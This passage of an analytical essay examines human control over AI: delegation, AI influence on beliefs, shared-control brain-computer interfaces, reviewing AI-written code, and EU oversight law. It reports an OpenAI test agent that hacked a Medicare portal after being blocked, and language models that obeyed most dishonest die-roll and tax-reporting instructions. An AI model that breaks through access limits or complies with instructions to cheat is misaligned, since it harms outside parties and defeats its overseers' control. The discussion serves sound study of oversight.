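The most detailed account of such a change concerns a single person. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes about 23 kilobytes of instructions that Cheng wrote for a commercial language model, meant to make it act as a "second brain". One file described Cheng's values, attachments and sense of self, and another told the model when to use that material and when to ignore it.

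Cheng worked through the night to finish the system, and wrote to a friend that it "can think for me, it can reflect for me". Within two days, Cheng was on a shared-screen call, typing what another person said into the model instead of answering. The observer first thought this was a demonstration.

Cheng also asked a second acquaintance, whom the paper calls Giovanni, for criticism that did not come from an AI. When it arrived, Cheng had the system write the reply and did not say so. Giovanni noticed a "bot quality" in the reply. Cheng recovered after a long medicated sleep, but had several more sessions with the system before it became boring.

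Cheng and Song blame the design. They argue that an instruction to ignore a text can't remove its influence while the text is still in the conversation, because a language model gives at least some weight to all the text it is given. This is true of standard language models, but the weight can be tiny, so the argument doesn't show that the personal file caused what happened. A second version, which required a new conversation for each way of working, led to no similar trouble, but by then Cheng had also slept and knew what to look out for.

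One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or why. This case also has strong alternative explanations. Cheng has bipolar disorder, had gone without sleep, and was the designer, the subject and the main analyst. One of the two observers later became the co-author. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a hypomanic episode, and it doesn't claim that typical users would react the same way. Its most useful detail is that Cheng accurately described at the time what was happening, but still continued.

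### Options that never come to mind

In the cases so far, the user saw the words that influenced her. The "System 0" proposal, by Chiriatti and colleagues, concerns influence that happens earlier. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, 2026) describe System 0 as an outer layer, added by AI, that processes information and passes on results, which people may accept without much scrutiny. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (*AI as Part of Self*, 2026) make the stronger claim that AI acts before conscious deliberation begins, at a level that ordinary oversight cannot reach.

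Suppose the resident asks how she could respond to the council, and the chatbot suggests supporting the plan, opposing it or asking for a delay. She weighs all three carefully but doesn't think of proposing that the street be closed only during school hours. Nobody has argued her out of that idea, and checking each suggestion wouldn't bring it to mind.

The proposal is plausible but untested. Gutoreva and colleagues argue for their position without running an experiment, and researchers at a workshop reported by Viberg and colleagues called for rigorous studies of how people and AI should share such work. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest mutual information as one measure, a statistic for how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. But it is symmetrical, so a high value would not show whether the AI was influencing the person or the person was influencing the AI. A more direct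 test would leave an option off the chatbot's list at random and count how many people thought of it anyway. It would need a comparison group using a search engine or a human adviser, since they omit options too.

### When a changed preference means lost control

Suppose the resident now supports the closure, partly because of the chatbot. Has she lost control of her own opinion, or just changed her mind?

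A natural test of whether a user has lost control of her views is whether she would reject a new view on learning what caused it. She will probably keep a view that she formed from accurate accident figures, but she will want to think again if she learns that a developer paid for the chatbot's support. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the speaker clearly keeps control by this test. She is looking for a word to describe a philosopher's prose, a colleague offers "abstruse", and she adopts it gladly because it expresses an opinion she already had. They also discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements without her being fully aware of it. Many players would be happy to learn of this, so an influence can go unnoticed without reducing their control.

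The person judging the AI's influence has already been changed by it. Most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes. Cheng understood the cause but kept going, then disowned the AI-written reply after a night's sleep. Knowing the cause is therefore not enough while the person is still under its influence. A fair test would ask for the person's judgment after some time away from the system, and would tell them specifically how their views had changed. The general warnings in the autocomplete experiments did little, but "your answer moved half a point towards the assistant's position" might have done more.

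Another answer is that a user loses control when she could not have resisted the change. This fits compulsion and severe dependence, but it also counts being convinced by good reasons as a loss of control. Someone who follows a proof that there is no largest prime number can't help believing it, but we wouldn't say she has lost control of her mind. The answer also misses harmful influence that people can resist. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. The other 52% did not, which suggests that people could resist the AI, but that wouldn't excuse it if it had persuaded the first group with false claims.

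Perhaps, then, the question is whose interest the change serves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people shopped for a book with a chatbot's help, and one in five products was randomly marked as sponsored. By chance, people would have chosen a sponsored product about 20% of the time. They chose one 26.8% of the time when the chatbot only placed sponsored products first. When it actively promoted them, people chose one 55.5% of the time, even though the products were labelled and the shoppers knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them. Because the sponsored products were picked at random, they were very unlikely to be the best fit for most of these shoppers.

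Whether the resident's new preference is her own depends on what she would say about its cause once she was free to consider it, whoever's interests the change served. The AI that raised money for Save the Children served someone other than the donor, yet many donors may be glad they gave. Drift may serve nobody's interest and still leave the resident with a view she would disown. A hidden sponsor, like an inability to stop, is a good reason to investigate a change of mind, but neither settles whether the new preference is hers.

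### Books and friends change people too

An obvious objection is that people also get their opinions from parents, novels, newspapers and friends, often without remembering how. If being influenced meant losing control over one's opinions, nobody would ever have had that control.

The objection is right about influence in general, and some of the evidence supports it. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seems to have won by ordinary means, giving people more claims than a human could type. When it was limited to human speed, it was no more persuasive than a good debater.

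Still, the resident's conversation with the chatbot is private and responds to her. A book is the same for every reader, so critics can point out its slant and she can lend it to a neighbour who disagrees. A slant in a popular model also reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a friend with odd views on the death penalty influences a few people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

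In one fairly direct comparison, reported by Digital Watch, biased suggestions offered while people were writing changed their opinions more than prewritten arguments did. This suggests that words offered in the middle of a person's own sentence affect her differently from words she knows to be someone else's. It doesn't show that AI changes people more than novels or friendships do, because the comparison was only with short written arguments.

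Some friends will also encourage a delusion, but most people have several friends, who disagree with one another and sometimes with them. The resident can benefit from showing her letter to someone who took no part in the conversation, but only if she then listens and answers for herself. Cheng asked Giovanni for this kind of outside view, and the system wrote the reply.

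## What is handed over when a decision is delegated

Cheng could have written a reply to Giovanni and asked the system to correct the spelling. Instead, the system wrote the whole reply, so it decided which criticisms to accept and how to answer them. Both would count as getting help with a reply, but in the second case Cheng handed over nearly all the decisions.

### The parts of a decision

A decision has at least six parts: setting the goal, gathering information, proposing options, choosing one, acting on it and checking the result. A person can delegate each part separately. Suppose a clinic manager has 200 applications for one receptionist job. The table shows who does what at three levels of delegation.

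| Part | AI summarizes | AI shortlists | AI hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Gathering information | AI | AI | AI |
| Proposing options | Manager | AI picks ten people | AI |
| Choosing | Manager | Manager | AI |
| Acting | Manager | Manager | AI sends the offer |
| Checking | Manager reads some applications in full | Manager interviews the ten | Manager, after the offer has gone out |

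When the AI shortlists 10 of the 200 applicants, it alone decides to reject the other 190. The manager chooses from the remaining 10, though she would probably say that she hired the receptionist herself.

Even an AI that only summarizes job applications has some influence over who is hired. If it leaves out the year one applicant spent running a pharmacy counter, a clinic could pass over its best candidate.

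When a manager delegates hiring to an AI, she may hand over part of the goal too, even though she seems to keep it. If she asks for "the best candidate", the AI has to decide what "best" means. If it relies on records of people the clinic hired before, it will favour similar candidates, whether or not she wants them.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design for AI in virtual and augmented reality, describes a role called the "agentic worker". An AI in this role carries out tasks, but it submits proposals for a person's approval, and the person can reverse what it does. The clinic's agent could work this way by doing everything up to the offer and then waiting for the manager's approval. The manager would then check before the offer was sent instead of after, which matters a great deal to an applicant who might otherwise receive one by mistake.

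### Delegation that nobody decided on

If the manager sorts the applications by date in a spreadsheet, she is only using a tool. She knows exactly what the sorting does, and she still has to judge who would make a good receptionist. If she asks an AI to rank the applicants by suitability, the ranking contains judgments she would otherwise have made herself. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models are neither mere tools nor agents. They extend people's purposes, but they also filter and rank things in ways that guide what people do.

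A ranking becomes delegation when the manager gives it authority. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) defines delegated agency as goal-directed behaviour by an artificial system that people have authorized and limited for a specific purpose. Her use of the AI meets this definition if she decides that it will pick ten people, tells it what to look for, and arranges to check some of the rejections.

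She could also reach the same division of labour by accident. She might intend the ranking as a rough guide and read every application the first time, half of them the second time, and only the top ten after that. The AI then rejects 190 people, just as it does when it shortlists, but she never authorized this or set limits on it. She might not immediately know whether she or the AI had turned down the applicant in 150th place.

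People can also give up a decision while knowing that they shouldn't. Noller discusses what the philosopher Aagaard calls "digital akrasia", acting against one's better judgment when a device draws one in. A manager in this position already knows that she has stopped reading applications, so a rule that hides the ranking until she has read twenty of them would probably help her more than being told.

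### Measuring amplification against delegation

Di Santi and Florida offer a way to measure whether an AI strengthens people's thinking or replaces it. They call it "amplification" when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone and the person's own ability holds steady or improves. They call it "delegation" when the person hands over more and more of the reasoning, often weakening that ability. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, since a manager may delegate the payroll for years and still be able to do it well.

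Their measures use three scores on the same kind of task: Q<sub>H</sub> for the person alone, Q<sub>A</sub> for the AI alone and Q<sub>HA</sub> for the two together.

- The Cognitive Amplification Index, CAI*, is the pair's proportional gain over its better member, which was about −17% for the doctors with GPT-4.
- The Dependency Ratio, D = Q<sub>A</sub> / Q<sub>HA</sub>, is meant to show how far the result depends on the AI.
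- The Human Reliance Index, HRI = 1 − D, is meant to show how much the person contributes.
- The Human Cognitive Drift Rate, HCDR = (Q<sub>H</sub>(t<sub>2</sub>) − Q<sub>H</sub>(t<sub>1</sub>)) / (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>), is how fast the person's score changes between two tests taken without the AI.

In Di Santi and Florida's worked example, an engineer finds the cause of 70% of faults alone, the AI finds 80%, and together they find 92%. CAI* is therefore 0.15, D is 0.87 and HRI is 0.13. The pair does better than either does alone, but Di Santi and Florida class any D between 0.8 and 1 as AI-dominated. If the engineer's unaided score then fell from 70% to 64% over six months, HCDR would be −1 percentage point a month, and they would call the arrangement delegation however well the pair was doing.

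The Dependency Ratio (D) doesn't really measure dependence. With an AI that scores 80% alone, D can't fall below 0.8, so even a pair that gets every case right would only just reach the "balanced" range. An engineer who also scores 80% alone and never looks at the AI would have a D of 1. Whenever the AI scores higher alone than the engineer does, D equals 1/(1 + CAI*), so it adds no information to the first measure.

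HCDR is more useful, because it requires someone to test people without the AI. But the only evidence for the framework is a simulation, and the researchers wrote its rules for learning and forgetting. Full delegation left the simulated people with minimal skill, yet their average HCDR was only −0.0004, with a standard deviation about ten times as large. These figures come from the final stretch of each run, when most of the skill had presumably already gone. A company that starts testing its staff two years after they began using AI could find no drift for the same reason.

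Even with the added term for human ability, amplification appeared in only 556 of 1,215 runs, and in none where the AI's reliability was 0.9. This at least agrees with the experiments on real pairs, where the pair tends to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better member.

### Sharing control by degrees

A person and a machine can also share the same part of a decision. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a popular formula for this, called linear blending, in which a robot combines the person's command with the machine's:

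output = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The person has full control when α is 0, and the machine does when α is 1. Suppose a person steers a robot arm straight ahead, at 0°, while the machine infers that she wants an object at 40°. If α is 0.75, the arm moves at 0.25 × 0° + 0.75 × 40° = 30°.

In that system, α rises as the machine becomes more confident about what the person wants, but it never exceeds 0.8. The cap ensures that she always has some control, though less than her share suggests. If the machine is wrong and she wants to go straight ahead, she has to steer at −120° to cancel its command when α is 0.75 and at −160° when α is 0.8, and few people would think of steering almost backwards to go forwards.

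*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a system that gives the person a larger share of control when her command and the machine's differ widely, so that she can break away from the machine's guidance. The system thus treats her disagreement as evidence that the machine's prediction is wrong, even when that prediction has high confidence.

Some commands have no sensible average. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that if a person commands "up" and the machine commands "right", no single definite command combines the two. An average can also be worse than either command. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, blending their commands could drive her into it. One of them then needs full control, which means setting α to 0 or 1. A manager and an AI that choose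 different candidates for a job can't average their choices either.

People don't always want a machine to have more control when that would improve performance. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred having more control themselves, even though a high degree of machine autonomy can outperform direct control by brain signals.

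### An AI copilot for brain signals

Brain-computer interfaces turn brain activity into commands for a device. In some, the user directs each movement, which takes a lot of mental effort. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes others in which the machine infers the user's goal and either carries out the action or combines the user's input with its own predictions. Erratic or wrong help can make the user more frustrated.

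Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles tested a noninvasive brain-computer interface with four people, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, and software translated it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI "copilot" helped by inferring what the participants were trying to do.

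In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. Special Education Today quotes the research paper's finding that he also hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate.

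*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) also reports results for a simpler task, in which each attempt involved moving one block to one target. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
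| Unimpaired, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot roughly doubled or tripled the successes of the unimpaired participants. The paralysed participant still failed more than two thirds of the time, but all his successes depended on the copilot. They also depended on him, because he still made the choice by steering the arm towards the block, and delegated only the grasping and placing.

The arm picked up or put down a block automatically once it came within 2.54 cm of a suitable place. In some early trials with the paralysed participant, the copilot also estimated which block or target he was heading for, sometimes wrongly. Once the arm picked up the wrong block, which delayed him by 5.3 seconds. Twice it failed to put a block down on a target it had reached, causing delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Participants could correct a misplaced block by picking it up again, so a wrong estimate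 only delayed them, but the consequences would be worse if the arm were holding a cup of hot tea.

These results apply to people whose brain signals the software could already read. Lee and colleagues tried the system for a day with two other paraplegic people but stopped because it could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough. They point out that other movements or mental tasks might have worked for these two.

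*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that sharing control can improve movements while making it harder to tell how much the user controls and how much the system contributes. For example, an assistant that adapts to increase the number of blocks moved might take over more and more of the choice, and the number would rise even if the user felt less able to do what he wanted. The paper calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting" and proposes checking for it by measuring outcomes that matter to the user alongside immediate performance.

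### Goals vague enough to allow cheating

A user of the copilot wants it to work out what he means, but people may sometimes prefer a machine to infer something they would rather not say.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people rolled a die in private and earned as many cents as the number they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

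In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. Köbis and colleagues varied how people instructed the machine.

| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
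| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by suggesting that many people avoid profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. With the dial, she can ask for profit and leave the machine to find the method. The rule-writer still chooses what to report, whereas the person with the dial chooses only the goal. Unlike Midas, who suffered because his wish left out something he wanted, she benefits from leaving the method out of her instruction.

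This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Rules are the most explicit kind of instruction, yet honesty still fell by 20 points when people used them, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps simply having something else report the lie makes lying easier. The dial may also exaggerate the effect of vagueness, since only one of its seven settings asked for complete accuracy. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern.

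People today usually give AI agents tasks in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report their rolls, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with rules. People asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar game about tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

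The human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 42% of human agents obeyed fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll game, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%. Many of the people who refused gave up a bonus they could have earned by complying.

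Three other models also mostly obeyed. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. But somebody would have to write such a ban for every task, and the person giving a dishonest instruction has little reason to add one.

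In a separate experiment, people could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company that sells agents might therefore lose customers by making them more honest. However, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax games said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future, and Köbis and colleagues suggest making doing it oneself the default.

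### Whether to delegate moral decisions

Suppose an emergency department has one free bed and two patients who need it. A nurse normally decides who gets it, and the hospital is considering letting an AI decide instead.

The first argument for using the AI is consistency. Two nurses may choose differently between the same patients, and the same nurse may choose differently at the start and end of a shift. A fixed program can apply one standard to everyone. It doesn't get tired or overwhelmed when forty people arrive at once, and the hospital can withhold details from it that might bias a nurse, such as a patient's accent. The hospital can also test the program on a thousand invented cases before any patient depends on it, while no nurse would have time to work through that many.

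Delegating may improve how people treat one another. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, which found that delegating to artificial agents fostered prosocial behaviour in a game where a group shared a risk. This may be because people who instruct an agent in advance have to settle on a policy before they are tempted to break it.

But a standard can be wrong even when it is applied consistently. If the AI learns from records in which one group of patients waited too long, it may make that group wait too long at every hospital that uses it. Nurses have biases too, but they don't all have the same ones, and a colleague may notice and object.

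The nurse may also lose practice. She may need her judgment on the night the system fails, or when a patient is unlike any the AI has seen. Defenders of delegation can answer that a nurse who no longer makes fifty routine choices has more time for the two hard ones. Who is right depends largely on whether people learn to make hard moral choices by making easy ones. If they do, handing over the routine cases will eventually make the nurse worse at the hard cases she keeps.

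The patient who has to wait may also want to know why. The nurse can explain her decision, listen to the patient's objection and reconsider. An AI can generate reasons, but they may not describe what produced its decision, as with the coding agent that said it had "panicked". Nurses also sometimes invent reasons after the fact, but a nurse who says she put the child first because he was struggling to breathe has committed herself to doing the same for the next child who is, and her colleagues can hold her to it.

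Radanliev argues that artificial systems can exercise authority that people delegate to them but are not moral agents, because moral agency requires intention, an understanding of norms, and accountability. On his view, responsibility stays with the people who design these systems and delegate to them. If he is right, the hospital still needs a person who can defend each decision, and that person can't do so honestly without knowing the reasons for it.

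The experiments on cheating suggest a further argument against delegation. If a hospital director orders staff to move donors to the front of the queue, some nurses will refuse, and delegating the queue to an obedient machine removes that protection. A machine that reliably refused would protect patients better than nurses do, since 42% of the human agents in the experiments obeyed dishonest instructions. But the director who gives the order may also decide what the machine is allowed to refuse.

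The hospital could delegate only part of the decision. The nurse would choose, and the AI would alert her when her choice differed from how she had treated similar patients. She would still get practice at making the decision and have her own reasons for it, but she would have to explain the difference or reconsider. This would give the hospital some of the consistency it wants, as long as she doesn't start changing her decisions just to stop the alerts.

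### Approving what an agent proposes

When an AI system asks for approval before each action, a person who approves without reading has handed over both the final choice and the job of checking it, even though the records show that she did both.

Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve 60 actions a day, and reading each request properly takes a minute. Reading them all would take an hour, so she reads 15 and approves the rest without reading them. If one of the 60 would do serious damage but looks like the others at a glance, there is a 75% chance that she approves it unread.

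The time people spend on each request is better evidence of whether they read it than how often they approve. If the agent is good, a programmer who reads everything will still approve nearly everything, so an approval rate of 98% fits both careful and careless users. But nobody can review forty lines of code in two seconds. A direct test would include a few requests that any attentive reader would reject, block them from taking effect, and count how many people approved them.

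Partial checking is normal even without agents. In the die-roll experiment, people who trained a machine saw only five of the ten reports in each set of examples. Köbis and colleagues designed it this way to imitate programmers, who rarely inspect a whole dataset.

An agent could ask less often, for instance only before actions that are hard or impossible to undo. If it made five requests a day, the programmer could read them all in five minutes. She would then depend on the agent, or whoever wrote its rules, to recognize which actions are hard to undo. She would also depend on being able to stop the actions it takes without asking if something went wrong.

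## Keeping control of a coupled system

A stop button gives a programmer only part of the control she needs over an agent. She also has to notice when something goes wrong, understand it and press the button before the agent does damage.

### Being able to stop a machine without knowing when

Wiener explained the difference in 1960 by comparing paralysis with locomotor ataxia. A patient with paralysis can't move his legs. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves but still can't stand up, because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. People adjust what they do by feedback from what they sense, so losing sensation can disable them as badly as losing movement. Someone in charge of a machine may likewise be able to switch it off but lack the information she needs to know when she should.

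Feedback also has to arrive in time. Wiener points out that a car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees and stop. Wiener accepts that people can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but that may be long after the machine has finished. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener says that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. He attributes such problems to a mismatch between two time scales and says they arise whichever party is slower.

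These points suggest a definition. A person controls a machine if she can find out what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and change or stop it before it does harm:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until the harm

Paralysis makes the time to act infinite, and ataxia does the same to the time to notice.

An incident from June 2026 resembles ataxia. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent visited an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. When it was blocked from some of the information, it hacked into the portal and opened non-public files.

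Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed, and TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* gives the date OpenAI discovered the breach.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 11 August | 54 |
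| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 89 |

OpenAI could presumably have ended the test at any moment, but it didn't know it had a reason to. It must have kept some record of the agent's actions, because its security team found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By then nearly eight weeks had passed. The portal's refusals clearly showed that something was wrong, but they went to the agent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have seen them at the time.

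The Australian government lacked the information for even longer. OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notification to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

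OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. The agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The government called the impact relatively minor, but that was more because of what the portal contained than because anyone had control over the agent.

This was delegation, since nobody was thinking along with the agent. A person who works closely with an AI gets feedback at every step, but she can still lose control if the steps come faster than she can judge them.

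### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

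By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI. AI may not account for the whole increase. In their main analysis, He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

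A colleague normally reviews a change before it becomes part of the product. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The table shows how reviewing changed over the study.

| Share of changes that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
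| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total number of changes grew. For every 100 changes early on, there were about 310 at the end. On the same scale, the number that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so people were not simply neglecting their work. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The code doesn't seem to have become much worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures miss some defects and can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

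People had still lost some control, even if the results were good. For about a third of the changes, no colleague judged the code before it took effect. The AI reviewers may have caught most of the mistakes, but somebody has to check whether they did. The company's target, the number of completed changes, doesn't measure this.

### Tracking and tracing

Being involved in a decision is poor evidence that a person controls it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. In an extreme case, a person's whole job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. She controls nothing that matters, even though nothing happens until she presses the button.

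Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what more she would need. Their question comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about the control people need over their own actions in order to be responsible for them. Citing Clark and Chalmers, they argue that if a person's decision-making can include devices, conditions for controlling one's own decisions can apply to the person and the device together. They propose two necessary conditions:

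- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: what the system does goes back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has what *Many roads lead to Rome* quotes them as calling a "proper moral understanding".

Tracking requires more than right answers. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. But most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Because it didn't track the difference between the animals, its good record was no guide to what it would do when circumstances changed.

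Tracing allows a person to exercise control before the crucial moment. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash could still have avoided drinking. Similarly, a pilot has only a fraction of a second to avoid a collision, so he normally lets an automatic system steer the plane away. But he can check before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. This partly answers Wiener's worry about speed, because someone too slow to interrupt a machine can still limit in advance what it can do, for example by letting it read files but not change them.

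OpenAI's agent failed the tracking condition. The portal's owners had a reason to keep certain files private, and the agent kept going after the portal blocked its access. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Someone at OpenAI presumably decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, but the published accounts don't show whether that person understood what the agent might do.

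The two conditions don't guarantee that the person using an AI controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of the user's, and that it can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. For example, a company may have excellent control of a shopping chatbot that steers customers towards sponsored products. Even an AI that tracks its user's reasons gives her less protection if those reasons came from the AI.

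### Supervising a machine or working alongside it

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare two ways of controlling an AI system while it runs. Under supervision, a person plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Under teaming, the person and the machine work on the task together and change who does what as they go.

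Supervisors have long used a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it notifies her in time for her to stop it, at level 7 it notifies her afterwards, and at level 8 it does so only if she asks. OpenAI's agent comes closest to level 8, since the company learned of the break-in by searching for such incidents afterwards.

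The main trouble with supervision is that people who only watch tend to lose track of what is happening. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that weren't there. An investigation found that its operators often lost track of what was in the air.

Organizations often respond to a slow or inattentive supervisor by automating more of the work, which leaves her with even less idea of what is going on. Similarly, the company that He and colleagues studied relied more on AI reviewers as its human reviewers fell behind. Tsamados and colleagues think large general-purpose models make supervision harder still, because a person can't easily spot abnormal behaviour in a system whose normal behaviour she can't predict.

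Teaming, they argue, has four requirements:

- a shared understanding of the task and of what each party can and can't do
- good communication, including about doubts and failures
- commitment, meaning that each party sticks to an agreed course when the other needs to rely on it
- conventions that develop as the two work together repeatedly

Commitment helps people keep control because it lets them see departures from what was agreed. If a writer and a chatbot have agreed that it will only shorten her paragraphs, a new claim in the third paragraph stands out. If she has told it to "improve" the text, she has no clear limit to check that claim against.

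Teaming can therefore prevent something like ataxia, because the person stays involved and keeps getting information. But the evidence that it works is limited. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments that found a severe lack of tests in real settings, since most of the experiments took place in laboratories and used simulations or computer games. They also acknowledge that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on control.

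A closer partnership may also make the person's judgment less independent of the machine's. Teaming suits coupled systems, but she can't team up with an agent that works while she sleeps. For delegated work, she still needs limits set in advance on what the agent can do and a way to learn quickly that it has gone wrong.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so the article would cover the clinic manager's AI. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

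- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The first three abilities guard against ataxia in Wiener's sense, and the last two against paralysis. The article's requirements therefore go well beyond a stop button. But they mostly concern what a person can do, and a manager who can override a ranking may never examine it closely enough to see a reason to override it.

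Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties also do little for someone who thinks with a general chatbot all day, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on how closely people rely on it.

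### Oliveira's fourth condition

Oliveira proposes a safeguard, which he calls maintainability, that would be part of coupling itself. It requires the person to keep evaluating whether the AI still meets the trust-and-glue conditions. If the AI fails one, she must expel it, which ends the coupled system. He also wants the AI to be subordinate to the person by design and to have a switch-off mechanism before anyone couples with it. He advises people not to couple with AI until they understand it better.

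His argument runs roughly as follows:

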